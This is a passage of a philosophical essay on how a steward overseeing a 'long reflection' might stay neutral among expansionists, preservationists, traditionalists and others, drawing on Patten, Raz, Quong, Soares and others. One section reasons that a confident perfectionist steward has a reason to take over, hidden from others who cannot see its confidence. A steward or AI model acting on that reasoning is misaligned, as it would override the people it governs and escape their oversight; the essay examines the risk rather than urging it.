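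One participant in the forum discussion objects that Hanson underrates how much people already like things to stay the same. Most of human history was extremely static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, so humanity seems well adapted to a static society. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a long reflection would transform human nature, but it makes Hanson's other worry worse, because people who adapt easily to a static world will be slow to leave it. Some already favor never leaving. The reader of Forethought's newsletter who suggested keeping options open forever wanted society to give only provisional answers "even eons onwards", in case a vision that looked excellent turned out to be narrow and pitiable. That reader has an argument for continuing, so a steward couldn't dismiss everyone who wanted to continue as merely habituated.

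### Mistakes that people can undo

The usual reply to Hanson is that if people stop too early, settlers may leave for other galaxies and nobody will be able to call them back, whereas if people continue for too long, they can vote again later. Ord suggests in *The Precipice* that society might delay choices that would close off many others, or require a large supermajority for them, as people often do when they write constitutions. On this view, the threshold is higher for ending the reflection than for continuing it because only stopping too early is a permanent mistake, not because the rule favours any value system.

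Taken alone, this reply proves too much. Let *q* be the chance that it is still too early to stop, L the loss from stopping too early, and *c* the cost of waiting unnecessarily until the next vote. Continuing is better if

q × L > (1 − q) × c.

If L is a thousand times *c*, people should continue whenever *q* is above 1 in 1,001. They will nearly always have that much doubt about a question this large, so they would vote to continue almost indefinitely, each time for a good reason. They could end up in Hanson's permanent reflection without anyone becoming attached to it.

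Hanson's argument also casts doubt on the claim that people can revisit a decision to continue. The later voters will be different people, shaped by more years of waiting. Suppose that in every 20-year term there is a 1% chance that society permanently loses the will to end the reflection. Over 1,000 years, the chance of this happening is about 39%. Expansionists should count that risk as a major loss from continuing, and it could be far larger than any physical loss they suffer in the same period.

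Delay is still easier to reverse than expansion, though. A society that has lost interest in the stars could regain it in any later generation, as long as it survives and keeps the necessary knowledge. Recalling ships that have left for another galaxy would be much harder. Hanson's point therefore seems a weak reason to end the reflection early, but a good reason not to give a small minority a permanent veto.

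A threshold that falls over time would meet part of his objection. Ending the reflection might require 80% of votes in the first 20 years and five points less in each later 20-year term, reaching 50% after 120 years. From then on, the reflection would lapse unless a majority renewed it. The high threshold would prevent a passing enthusiasm from ending the reflection early, and lowering it would stop a small group from prolonging the reflection against everyone else's wishes. If most people became attached to waiting, they could still renew it forever, and no voting rule that follows the majority can prevent that.

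The steward could also require a simple majority for steps people could undo and a much larger majority for steps they couldn't. This fits Ord's requirement of confidence before each irreversible step, and the same rule would apply whichever party proposed the step. But the parties would disagree about which steps are irreversible. Preservationists would say that mining an ancient crater is irreversible. Present-focused people would say the same of every death that a faster schedule could have prevented, and would want a supermajority for delay.

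## The perfectionist objection: why be neutral about better and worse futures?

Most of the steward's difficulties come from refusing to say which of the five parties is right. Perfectionists, who hold that some ways of living are objectively better and that public power may promote them, would tell it to stop refusing. If some lives are better than others, presumably some futures are too, and a steward that is neutral between a wonderful future and a wretched one seems to make a serious mistake.

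### Perfectionist views of the state

Joseph Raz, who denied that there are rational grounds for choosing one baseline over another, was also a leading perfectionist. He started from autonomy, which means being at least part author of your own life. Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher and critic of Raz, told Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that Raz thought autonomy was valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. On Raz's view, the state should therefore protect liberal rights but also encourage valuable ways of life and discourage worthless ones, for example with subsidies and taxes. He feared that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

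In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher argues that the state may promote good lives, just as private individuals may, though he doesn't think it exists to realise some ideal of life. He holds that no kind of reason is off limits in politics. He would keep most of the rights that liberals defend, since even a long list of rights leaves plenty of room for policies that encourage people to live well. Without such policies, he believes, many people will have worse lives than they could have had.

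Steven Wall argues that defenders of neutrality overvalue agreement and undervalue other goods. Arneson, who wrote *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy*, says in *Description of Research* that he has always resisted theories on which a society could be just whether or not its members lead genuinely good lives. He values opportunities only for what people get out of them, so he thinks we would have no duty to provide an opportunity if we knew it would do nobody any good. This view challenges a steward who wants to keep every option open.

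Perfectionists also differ over whether the state may promote good lives or must do so, a distinction Tahzib (2019) draws in a doctoral thesis on the debate. If promoting good lives is only permitted, a steward could still choose to be neutral without doing anything wrong. The objection to a neutral steward therefore needs something closer to the claim that promoting good lives is required.

### The case against a neutral steward

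The perfectionist's argument can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some futures are better than others.
2. A steward can have good grounds for believing which ones are better.
3. It can promote those futures at acceptable cost.
4. A steward that stays neutral therefore wastes value.

Neutrality could waste an enormous amount of value. If taking sides raised the chance of the best future by one percentage point, the expected gain would be about 1% of what the affectable universe could hold, or 200 million galaxies' worth. The expansion of space would take roughly sixty million years to carry that many galaxies out of reach. Both expansionists and preservationists could make this calculation, though expansionists would count settled galaxies and preservationists untouched ones.

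Most defenders of neutrality don't argue by denying the first premise, that some futures are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the most influential critics of perfectionism grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some lives are better. Denying the premise wouldn't guarantee neutrality anyway. Sher points out that people who think only enjoyment or satisfied desires matter can still want the state to promote whatever produces most of them. They usually have a special reason to distrust the state, since people know their own desires best, but a steward can't leave the choice to people who don't exist yet.

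A better reply to the first premise comes from Raz's own pluralism, which holds that many good ways of life are incompatible and equally worthy of respect. Perhaps a galaxy full of happy people and a galaxy left as it was are both good, and there is no rational way to rank them. The steward would then have no reason to favour either, but it would still have a reason to prefer both to a galaxy full of agony, and that is enough for the first premise. The parties also may not accept pluralism. A strict preservationist, for example, thinks settlement is wrong, not a different kind of good.

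History counts against the second premise. Reiff (2022), in *Neutrality and Excellence*, distinguishes soft perfectionists, who admire something like Aristotle's virtues, from hard perfectionists, who identify excellence with a particular race, religion, sex or class. He says most regimes that have held power were hard perfectionist. Their rulers presumably also thought they had good grounds. Perfectionists can reply that legal rights protect people from the worst abuses, and that a state too incompetent to promote good lives may also be too incompetent to enforce justice.

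That seems a fair reply on behalf of an ordinary state, but the main reason for a long reflection is that humanity doesn't yet know which future is best. So the second premise is weakest when the reflection begins, except when applied to a few judgements that hardly anybody disputes, such as that pointless agony is bad. It should become more plausible if the reflection goes well.

Several objections to the third premise are weaker when applied to the universe than to somebody's life. Kymlicka, for example, argued that an activity can't improve people's lives unless they see its value themselves. This is plausible for prayer, but it doesn't bear on a preservationist who wants to protect distant stars for their own sake, whether or not that improves anyone's life. Quong objects that perfectionist policies are often paternalistic, because they assume that adults will choose badly if left alone.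 Arneson answers that acting on a justified belief in someone's incompetence is never wrongfully disrespectful in itself. In any case, a steward can reserve a galaxy for future people without judging how well anyone runs their own life.

### Opera, lacrosse and the unconvinced

Arneson imagines a state that could use a windfall to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. If opera really is a valuable art, it is hard to see who could complain. Patten discusses the example and calls it unlikely. But a steward would be in a similar position, since taxpayers did not pay for the asteroids.

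Patten's answer builds on two cases about lacrosse. In one, fans want their local authority to use general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility. The authority provides nothing comparable for other people, and the fans don't plan to repay the money through fees or ticket sales. This seems unfair to anyone who dislikes or doesn't care about lacrosse. Patten draws on Rawls's view that once wealth is justly distributed, people should pay for optional public goods in proportion to how much they benefit.

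In the other case, the authority puts a special tax on lacrosse to fund schools, because the fans are so keen that they will keep playing despite the tax. Rawls's principle doesn't cover this, since schools aren't an optional extra, but it still seems unfair to make lacrosse fans pay more for them than everyone else does. Patten thinks both policies deny some people a fair chance to pursue the aims they actually have.

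Perfectionists may say that the lacrosse example is irrelevant, because lacrosse is neither an especially good nor an especially bad way to live. They may add that when a policy promotes something better, the people who take it up benefit, so the burden disappears. Patten answers that no policy will persuade everyone. Those who remain unconvinced still bear the burden, and they may find their own way of life harder to pursue once others have left it.

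He applies this even to the windfall. If subsidised opera attracts some of the audience for musicals, the fans who remain may face higher prices and worse shows. Say a musical costs $30,000 to stage and 1,000 fans each pay $30 to cover it. If 400 of them switch to opera, the other 600 will have to pay $50. Patten grants that a modest subsidy could still be right on balance if it saved opera from vanishing. He claims only that it involves some unfairness, which the state needs a good enough reason to override.

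People unconvinced by a steward's view of the good could lose much more than cheap tickets. A city can have both opera and musicals, but nobody can settle a planet and also leave it untouched. The asteroids also have other uses, so handing all of them to expansionists denies everyone else a share. The objection that this is unfair doesn't depend on anyone having earned or paid for them. So Patten's reply seems stronger against a perfectionist steward than against a city council, at least on behalf of people who are already alive.

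### People whose values the policy will form

Most of the people affected by the steward's rules will live later, and the rules will help form their values. If expansionist schools educate the next ten generations, many pupils will grow up expansionist without ever having held another view. Patten's argument relies on people's existing preferences being hard to change. But the more successfully a policy forms people's preferences, the fewer people will be disadvantaged by disagreeing with it.

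Part of the reply still holds. No upbringing works on everyone, and if a trillion people eventually lived under the policy, the 1% who remained unconvinced would be ten billion people, more than are alive today. The policy would also burden the present generation, especially traditionalists, who care very much about what their descendants will believe.

Still, shaping everyone's values seems wrong for reasons beyond the risk that it might not fully work. Quong raises a similar problem for Raz. If autonomy is valuable only when people use it well, Raz's theory doesn't seem to rule out hypnosis that stops people from considering bad options. If Raz objects that hypnosis is manipulative, Quong thinks Raz should also give up many of the subsidies he favours, because they manipulate people too. Billingham argues in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*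 that some forms of perfectionism can avoid the charge of manipulation, as well as Quong's charges of paternalism and illegitimacy.

Sher argues that every government shapes people's preferences in ways that bypass their reasoning, so doing it on purpose doesn't reduce their autonomy any further. Children will get their values from somewhere whatever the steward does, but the steward can avoid pushing them all in the same direction. When thousands of communities raise children differently, they make different mistakes, and some people will be able to notice the mistakes of others. If one steward forms everybody's values and gets them wrong, there may be nobody who can recognise the mistake.

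This is a good reason not to shape a whole generation's values, but it isn't Patten's reason. It depends on the chance that the steward is wrong, not on unfairness to people who stay unconvinced.

### Fairness and uncertainty give different answers

Fairness and moral uncertainty support different policies, though people often appeal to both in defending neutrality. Fairness is owed to people, so it supports giving them equal standing, whatever the steward thinks of their views. Moral uncertainty is about the views themselves, and it supports weighting each one by how likely it is to be right.

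Imagine that a steward has credences (degrees of confidence) of 70%, 20% and 10% in three views, exactly one of which is right. Of every hundred people, 10 hold the first view, 30 the second and 60 the third. The steward divides some resources among the views, and each view values a share in proportion to its size. If we count getting everything as worth 1 on whichever view is right, which assumes a comparison scale, the expected value is

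0.7*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.1*c*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the three shares.

| Division | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Everything to the first view | 0.70 |
| 70%, 20% and 10%, matching the credences | 0.54 |
| A third each | 0.33 |
| 10%, 30% and 60%, matching the number of adherents | 0.19 |

Uncertainty alone gives the steward no reason to choose equal thirds. In this example, it favours giving everything to the first view. If resources have diminishing returns, so that each doubling of a share is worth the same amount, the best division with equal stakes is 70%, 20% and 10%. Equal thirds would then be best only if the stakes were 3.5 times as high on the second view as on the first, and 7 times as high on the third.

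Fairness between people doesn't support equal thirds either. If everyone has an equal claim, the shares should match the number of adherents, and the steward estimates that this is the worst of the four divisions. The gap between 0.70 and 0.19 is the waste that perfectionists complain about. A defender of fairness has to say that people's equal standing justifies at least some of that waste.

Simon Clarke offers a different argument from uncertainty, in a reply to Sher published alongside Schefczyk (2012), in *Neutralism, perfectionism and respect for persons*. Clarke worries that the true account of the good might justify oppression. If God exists and demands a certain kind of worship, for example, a perfectionist state might have reason to force people to attend. We don't know whether the good is like this. A neutral state may oppress people for other reasons, but it lacks this one, so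 Clarke thinks we should bet on neutrality. He calls this a reverse Pascal's wager, after Pascal's argument that it is safer to believe in God.

Sher argued that legal rights protect people enough, since the United States has both strong rights and public funding for the arts. Clarke replies that those rights may themselves be a neutral core, with perfectionist policies allowed only outside it. That seems right, and a steward could copy the arrangement.

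But Clarke's wager depends on his view that a neutral state gives up fairly little. A country without perfectionist policies might lose some good art, whereas a neutral steward might lose most of the value of the future, so the wager no longer clearly favors neutrality. The danger of oppression is also greater, since an oppressive steward could make its rule permanent. Clarke's argument gives the steward a strong reason to protect people from coercion, but not to give equal weight to every view about what should happen to the stars.

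### Disagreement about justice

Perfectionists also raise the asymmetry objection. Many liberals say the state must not act on ideas of the good life because reasonable people disagree about them. But reasonable people also disagree about justice, and these liberals still expect the state to enforce it. If disagreement rules out acting on ideas of the good life, it seems to rule out enforcing justice too.

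Quong answers by distinguishing justificatory disagreements, in which people share a standard for judging each other's arguments, from foundational ones, in which they don't. Fowler and Stemplowska (2014) set out his examples in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*. In the justificatory example, Tony and Sara disagree about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. He stresses religious freedom and she stresses equal opportunity, but each recognises the other's reason as a good one. In the foundational example, Mike and Sara disagree about recreational drugs. He appeals to the word of God, while she is an atheist who thinks morality concerns only how we treat other people, so they have no shared standard to argue from.

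Quong thinks Sara can be expected to accept losing a fair vote to Tony, because his policy rests on values she shares, but not to accept a policy that rests on Mike's values. He argues that disagreements about justice between reasonable people are always like the one with Tony, while disagreements about the good life are usually like the one with Mike. The claim about justice is true by definition, because he counts people as reasonable only if they already accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens.

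Fowler and Stemplowska reply with a dilemma about how much people must share for their disagreement to be justificatory rather than foundational. If they must accept every value that the other side appeals to, many ordinary disputes about justice will be foundational. If they need to share only a few basic values, such as freedom and equality, then Alice and Rob could have a justificatory disagreement about whether privacy at work matters at all. But if Rob loses the vote, nobody can tell him that the policy rests on a value he holds. He is expected to accept it only because he and Alice agree on the basics and the vote was fair, and people who disagree about religion could say the same.

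The dilemma is a serious problem for Quong and a worse one for a steward, because the parties a steward must be neutral between disagree about who is owed justice. Some would include digital minds or people who may never be born. A preservationist might say that an ancient world has claims of its own. Few of these disputes take place within a shared framework. Quong holds that laws need not be justifiable to people who reject his basic assumptions, though he insists that they keep the same basic rights as everyone else. If a steward treated traditionalists this way, it would settle part of the argument by deciding whom it had to convince.

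Justice and the good differ in a more practical way, which Patten touches on when he says that a state can refrain from perfectionist policies but not from all its other activities. A steward has to decide who may use which asteroid, and any decision, including a ban, treats the parties in a way they can call fair or unfair. It doesn't have to decide at the same time which future is best. So it may have to act on a disputed view of fairness sooner than on a disputed view of the good, but this doesn't show that its view of fairness is any better founded.

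### How a perfectionist steward would behave

A sensible perfectionist steward might act much like a neutral one for a long time. Let *p* be its confidence that its favourite future is the best one, and *r* the probability that the reflection, if left alone, will end by choosing the best one. Ignoring the small physical cost of waiting, the steward should leave the reflection alone as long as

*r* > *p*.

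With *p* at 70% and *r* at 80%, even a mild bias would be a mistake. If the steward rigged the debate so that its favourite replaced the reflection's own result one time in ten, the chance of ending with the best future would fall to

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%.

So this steward would protect open debate and avoid irreversible steps, because it wants to find the best future and expects the reflection to make finding it more likely.

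Wall describes another situation in which a perfectionist would act neutrally. If several ideals are available in a society, people there hold them, and they can't be ranked by reason, a state that promotes the good should be neutral in its support for them. A steward who came to think that settled and untouched galaxies were equally good in different ways could follow this principle by dividing its help evenly between expansionists and preservationists. It would give no such help to a group that wanted to create suffering for its own sake.

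A neutral steward might also refuse to help that group, since it can act on whatever all five parties accept. As Schefczyk points out, people can agree on a policy for different reasons. The five parties could all support a ban on torturing digital minds, some because it causes suffering and others because their religion forbids cruelty. Both kinds of steward would then have the same law, so neutrality would waste nothing.

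Perfectionist and neutral stewards would differ in how they treat views that the perfectionist thinks are probably wrong. Suppose traditionalism is dying out and the perfectionist steward gives it a 1% chance of being right. That steward might fund an archive in case it has made a mistake, but it wouldn't spend much on keeping traditional communities alive. A neutral steward might owe those communities the same support as any other, because of the people in them.

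The two would also differ about when to stop. If a perfectionist steward is 95% sure of its answer but gives the reflection only an 80% chance of getting it right, it has a reason to take over. A steward can reach 95% by learning more or by spending years among people who agree with it, and it may not be able to tell which. The other parties can't see its confidence and would know only that its rules had been fair so far.

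## Equal treatment as a weaker ideal, and what it rests on

The other parties could try to prevent a takeover by writing neutrality into the founding treaty. An obvious clause would let the steward impose a rule only for reasons that everyone living under the rule could reasonably accept. Perfectionists will reject that clause, and so will traditionalists who think the steward should act on revealed truth. The steward seems to violate the clause if it imposes the clause on them anyway.

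### Does neutrality defeat itself?

Wall (2002), in *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?*, pressed this objection against public reason liberalism, the view that a state may use its power only on grounds that all reasonable citizens can accept. Bespalov (2021), in *Against Public Reason's Alleged Self-Defeat*, breaks the argument into steps. For a steward, they run as follows:

1. A rule is legitimate only if it rests on reasons that we can reasonably expect every party to accept.
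2. We can't reasonably expect every party to accept the reasons for step 1.
3. Step 1 has to meet its own standard.
4. Therefore step 1 is not legitimate.

Some philosophers deny the third step. Bajaj (2017) holds that the principle is a moral standard for laws and not a law, so it needn't pass the test it sets, just as a rule that umpires must be over 18 doesn't itself have to be over 18. Bespalov calls this a Pyrrhic victory, because if the principle can never become law, it will always be legal to ignore it. Several countries put the ban on established churches into their constitutions so that nobody would have to fight over it at every election. A steward's parties would want the same security, but a treaty clause that gave it to them would be a rule, and so would have to pass the test.

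Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, thinks the third step is true of only some versions of the principle. "Consensus" versions restrict the reasons people may use in politics, and the principle is one of those reasons, so it must pass its own test. "Convergence" versions test only coercive laws, and let each citizen accept a law for different reasons, so the test doesn't apply to the principle itself. But people who accept the convergence test can still disagree about which laws pass it. In his example, Becky thinks that every citizen has good enough reason to accept a law requiring cleaner exhausts. Colin accepts the same test but thinks Becky overestimates how much people trust the science. If laws were allowed only when nobody doubted their legitimacy, hardly any would be allowed. Billingham concludes that the correct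 view of legitimacy should prevail even over citizens who dispute it. This position is consistent, but it requires telling either Becky or Colin that they are wrong.

Others deny the second step by limiting who has to accept the principle. This can make the test too easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* repeats David Estlund's example of a principle that gives Albert sole authority over morality. Albert endorses it, so it passes its own test, but nobody else has any reason to care. A more appealing version, from Andrew Lister, counts only people who want civic friendship with those they deeply disagree with. Bespalov answers that the rest of us may not stop trying to justify our power to people just because they don't care about reciprocity, since they are the ones who most need convincing.

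Appealing to an ideal that perhaps everyone shares, such as respect for persons, may not be enough to support the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Wall's dilemma for this approach. People will dispute an ideal that is detailed enough to imply the principle, but one vague enough for everyone to share may not imply it. A traditionalist, for example, can sincerely respect the other four parties and think that respecting them means telling them the truth.

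Bespalov tries to defend the principle without relying on a shared morality. Many people think that punching someone who insults them is morally right and also that the law should forbid brawling. Similarly, devout citizens could accept a ban on established churches to keep the peace, without agreeing that freedom of conscience matters more than God's commands. He thinks that people who insist on imposing their morality through the law are treating politics as war, and that those who enforce the principle against them are only fighting a war they can't avoid.

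Peace is a reason most of the steward's parties could accept. It would be less useful to an expansionist faction that expects to win any race to settle space.

A concern for peace does not guarantee equal terms either. The steward who made expansionism the official value system because 60% of humanity believed in it was also trying to keep the peace.

### Neutrality that follows from another value

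Patten thinks the objection threatens only what he calls upstream neutrality, a principle that constrains every justification, including those of the most basic values. Downstream neutrality is more modest and follows, in certain situations, from values that aren't themselves neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has already decided to stay out. This policy is coherent even though friendship with Sweden isn't a neutral value.

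Patten starts from the value of fair opportunity for self-determination, which means that people should have a fair chance to pursue and fulfil the conception of the good they hold. He defends it on the grounds that activities seldom improve people's lives unless they fit what those people care about, and that it is valuable in itself for people to direct their lives by their own commitments. A steward could adopt a similar value, that everyone living under the rules should have a fair chance to work for the future they favour. It would announce this as a commitment it believes to be right. Nagel's objection that the supposedly neutral starting point is really individualist would then not apply, because the steward never claimed to have a neutral starting point.

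On Patten's account, though, the state has no reason to extend downstream neutrality to conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. People who demanded neutral treatment for such a view would be claiming an opportunity for themselves while asking the state to deny it to others.

This exclusion is fairly easy to apply to ways of life, since a monk doesn't need everyone else to be a monk. It is harder to apply to value systems, because they are about the whole future. Preservationists want nobody to settle the stars, while expansionists who want to settle every galaxy would leave nothing for the preservationists. Suffering-focused people want nobody to be free to create agony. If a view loses its claim to equal treatment whenever its success would frustrate other people's aims, the steward would have to exclude most of the parties it was supposed to treat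 equally.

A more workable test is what people are prepared to do. The steward could include anyone willing to rely on persuasion and agreement, and exclude those who would launch ships before the decision or silence their opponents. Most members of all five groups would pass, but some traditionalists would fail because they think their neighbours should be forbidden to hear false doctrines. Even a fair chance to persuade may not be enough for the losers. If 90% of humanity agrees to leave the universe untouched, the remaining expansionists have no opportunity left to expand.

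Neutrality can also be outweighed. Patten regards it as a weighty reason, but whether it prevails depends on how much a policy harms people's opportunities, how important the policy's purpose is, and whether anything less harmful would achieve it. For example, the steward should take metal from a crater that preservationists treasure if that is the only way to deflect an asteroid from Earth, but not to save 5% on the cost of a telescope.

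He gives extra weight to commitments that people feel they can't break without betraying an obligation, with religion the clearest case. A strict preservationist may feel the same about the first settlement beyond Earth, and the steward would have to judge whether that commitment also deserves extra weight. The more of these judgements the rules leave to the steward, the more a party that keeps losing will suspect the steward's motives.

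Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, asks whether Patten needs upstream neutrality. Without it, a perfectionist can keep the structure of his argument but substitute another value, such as a fair opportunity to flourish. If meaningful work is a large part of a good life, for example, this perfectionist would judge an economy partly by who has the chance to do it. Patten (2015) objects in *Equal Recognition*, a reply to critics of his book, that people who prefer leisure might end up with fewer resources for the life they want, which is unfair to them. He says this is a substantive argument, not an appeal to neutral reasons.

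The reply seems coherent. But a steward that relies on downstream neutrality can't tell a perfectionist that its rules rest on common ground, so it has to argue that the value they rest on is better than the perfectionist's.

### Handing the future to a good process

Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) seems to offer a way around this. Soares, who works on AI alignment, thinks a small group of AI developers may have to act to prevent a catastrophe. He agrees with critics that such a group must not then decide how the future goes. It should make the world safe and leave that decision to "some healthy process" that allows for moral growth. He rejects an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future. He cites Ord's long reflection, and adds that a shorter one would be better if it were enough.

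To show why nobody should lock in today's values, Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs 2,000 years ago. This will persuade anyone who thinks morality has improved since then. Traditionalists whose faith began in Roman times may think that its first followers had the right values and that much of what came later was decline. They need not think that moral change is usually growth to agree that Rome's rulers should not have locked in their values.

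Soares also lists values that he says alignment researchers generally take for granted: egalitarianism, non-nationalism, concern for future minds, moral humility, and a refusal to value only carbon-based minds. Present-focused people dispute the concern for future minds, at least as a priority, and many traditionalists dispute the moral humility. A process designed by people who take these values for granted would probably let dissenters make their case, but the dissenters would be arguing against values already built into its design.

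He complains that some listeners mistake such plans for one more faction. The complaint is partly fair, because a proposal about how to decide is different from a proposal about what to decide, just as an electoral law is different from a party's manifesto. But the suspicion is old. Nagel, in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, describes the fear that liberals' move to a higher level of impartiality "is a sham" that puts the state behind a secular, individualist morality. As some evidence of good faith, he points out that American liberals have long defended the free expression of people they detest. A steward could earn trust similarly, by protecting the process when it was going against the steward's own views.

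Soares expects little conflict of that sort. He guesses that extrapolating his own values (working out what he would want if he knew more and thought better) would lead to almost the same future as extrapolating everyone's, partly because he cares about humanity choosing for itself. That may be true of Soares, but a preservationist who regards settlement as a grave wrong might not let humanity decide, however much they reflected.

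The first reader to comment on the essay raised a harder case. This reader also worries about locking in values, but admits that preserving the future's freedom preserves the possibility of torture. The reader would most dread being offered a button that would end suffering forever but also lock in the reader's own opinions about what a flourishing life is. Following Soares's process would mean not pressing it, but many suffering-focused people would. The essay is best understood as a case for downstream neutrality that rests on fairness, human potential and moral progress, all of which Soares openly says he cares about.

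### Equal shares or equal success

If the steward accepts a value of this kind, it still has to say what counts as a fair opportunity. Patten's answer is equal treatment. The philanthropist gives two projects $50,000 each, even though one will do better with it, and the local authority opens its field to every team sport, even though there are too few cricketers to play. Lister changes the first example so that the philanthropist is funding after-school activities at two schools, one in a rich neighbourhood that can easily raise money and one in a poor neighbourhood that can't. Giving both schools the same amount then no longer seems to show equal concern.

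Some philosophers would go further and help the cricketers. *Against hands-on neutrality* (De Vries 2020) reports Denise Réaume's suggestion that the authority might owe them a Cricket Appreciation Day, or a match between visiting teams to show local people the beauty of the game. Patten sees the attraction of this, and grants that a bystander who lets a bully attack someone weaker can hardly claim to be neutral. But he thinks most people would find nothing unfair in the field policy. People who have a fair share of resources are responsible for their own aims, and if they choose an unpopular or expensive one, they can't complain that it succeeds less often. He admits that this depends on a wider theory that justice concerns the resources people get, not how well their lives then go.

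The condition about fair shares matters a great deal to a steward. If expansionists already own the rocket companies and most of the newspapers, giving each party the same grant would be like sending equal cheques to Lister's two schools. The steward would first have to decide how much of the expansionists' lead is unfair and correct that part. So equal treatment also needs a baseline. Unlike neutrality of effect, it offers a value for choosing one, fairness, although the parties may interpret fairness differently.

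### Three strategies and five value systems

Patten describes three ways a state can treat rival views equally. Under the first, privatization, the state makes general rules and gives no view special help, as when it protects basic liberties and leaves churches to fund themselves. A steward could let anyone publish, worship and recruit, and let any group apply for the same licence to use an asteroid. But a licence that lapsed unless its holder started mining would be useless to preservationists, so the rule would have to count leaving an asteroid alone as a way of using it.

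With generic entanglement, the state provides things that are useful to nearly everyone. A city that sends fire engines to a synagogue helps a religion, but it would send them to any other building too. The steward's equivalents are the short list of shared means, such as basic medicine, reliable records and inspectors.

Under the third strategy, evenhandedness, the state helps each view in a different way. A town that builds a skateboard park also tries to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts. If the steward paid for one party's trial habitat in orbit, it would owe the other four parties comparable help.

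| | General rules only | Things useful to nearly all | Matching support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionists | Can recruit and raise money while they wait | Gain from almost any new technology | A trial habitat |
| Suffering-focused people | Can campaign, but can't stop risky projects | Gain from inspection | Research on preventing suffering |
| Preservationists | Can protect only what they hold licences for | Lose if the goods make settlement easier | A protected region |
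| Traditionalists | Can live apart if they can afford to | Gain from medicine, but may distrust common schools | Their own schools and scholars |
| Present-focused people | Depend on private funds for new cures | Gain most from medicine | Extra medical research |

General rules are the easiest to check, but they favour whoever is already rich. Matching support gives every party something it wants, but the parties' projects conflict with one another in a way that sports facilities usually don't. A squash court doesn't harm swimmers, but a trial habitat is a defeat for strict preservationists, even with a reserve next to it.

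It is also hard to tell when two kinds of support are equal. A habitat might cost $10 billion, while a protected region costs almost nothing to run and its main cost is the mining that people give up. If the steward values the region at what miners would have paid for it, protecting a region full of platinum will count as lavish support for preservationists, even though they may care far more about ancient ice with no commercial value.

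De Vries argues that matching support is unaffordable if the state takes it seriously. If a town of 25,000 people builds a $360,000 skate park for its 1,000 skateboarders, it spends $360 on each of them. Giving the same amount to the 14,000 residents who play other sports would cost $5.04 million. Including residents who don't care about sport, except for 1,000 whose views are intolerable, would add $3.24 million, bringing the cost of compensation to 23 times that of the park. Compensating only those who play other sports would cost less but would be unfair, because people who hate sport would be paying to equalize support among those who like it.

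The steward can avoid most of the expense by fixing a budget before anyone proposes a project and then dividing it. The complaint about fairness remains, because someone who holds none of the five views and would rather have lower taxes still pays for other people's causes. De Vries also notes that Patten requires no compensation for policies that justice demands, and that these make up much of what states do. So if expansionists happen to learn how to move asteroids from an asteroid defence the steward builds, the steward owes the preservationists nothing.

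### Counting by view or by head

Suppose two views, A and B, receive half of the budget each. A's supporters then discover that they disagree about the ideal size of a population, and they form three schools. If every view gets an equal share, there are now four shares of a quarter, and A's family has three of them. Nobody has changed sides. In general, a view that splits into *n* schools while its rival stays united gets

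*n* / (*n* + 1)

of the total, so with nine schools it would have 90%. B's supporters would soon find some disagreements of their own.

The steward could split the budget equally among families of views and let each family divide its share. Someone would have to decide which views are related. Suffering-focused people and expansionists might both be utilitarians who differ over how much weight misery deserves, or they might be opponents with nothing important in common. If the steward put them in one family and left the other three views separate, each of the two would get an eighth of the budget instead of a fifth.

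Counting people avoids this, because A's supporters are just as numerous after they split. Patten also measures support per head. In his reply to critics, he discusses a group who come to believe they must worship on Tuesdays after their society has settled its days of rest. He thinks they may fairly ask to update the rules, but not for more than their numbers justify. A steward could treat value systems that appear during the reflection the same way, giving them a share from then on without reopening earlier decisions.

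Very small groups may get too little to be of any use. Patten accepts that a state can't offer every group costly rights such as an official language, but he says that offering them only to the majority is no fairer than offering them to the majority and a few minorities.

The larger difficulty is deciding whom to count. Suppose 4 billion of the 8 billion people alive are present-focused. If the steward counts only living people, the present-focused are entitled to half of the budget. If it also counts the next 80 billion people to be born, their share falls below 5%, unless later generations agree with them. The parties disagree about whether people who don't yet exist have claims on us, so the steward takes a side whichever way it counts. It also can't ask future people what they think, and their views will depend partly on how it spends the money.

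Animals raise a different problem, because they don't hold value systems. They could be counted only through representatives, and suffering-focused people and preservationists would both seek that role. Fish alone outnumber humans many times over, so if each fish counted as one, whoever spoke for them would control the budget.

Counting artificial minds would bring back the trouble with splitting. A digital mind that could copy itself once an hour, and whose copies did the same, would have more than 8 billion copies after 33 hours, all with the same opinions. The steward could count identical copies as one, but it would have to decide how different two of them must become before they count as two. Human families can also increase their share by having more children, but more slowly.

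Closing the register on the day the reflection begins would stop people from multiplying to gain influence. But if the reflection lasted centuries, everyone on the register might die. Their shares would have to pass to somebody, and if they passed to descendants, money could still go to a view that no longer had any supporters.

When the steward has to choose between two equally good policies, De Vries proposes a lottery weighted by how many people favor each. If 3 million people want an art museum and 1 million want an opera house, the museum should have a 75% chance. He thinks equal chances would give no weight to the interests of some of the museum's supporters. This lottery would suit a choice between two sites for the steward's headquarters, but it is a poor way to choose between settling the galaxies and leaving them alone. A view held by 1% of people would have a 1% chance of deciding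 the outcome for everyone, and someone would still have to decide who counts.

### The largest complaint and open bias

A steward could choose the rules that minimize the largest complaint any party has, instead of dividing things equally. Lister considers a related idea, which is to assign each view an ideal point among the possible policies and look for the policy with the smallest total distance from those points. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose four parties want to open 10% of the asteroid belt to mining and a fifth wants to open 50%. The total distance is smallest at 10%, where four parties get exactly what they want, but the largest complaint is smallest at 30%, where every party is 20 percentage points from its ideal.

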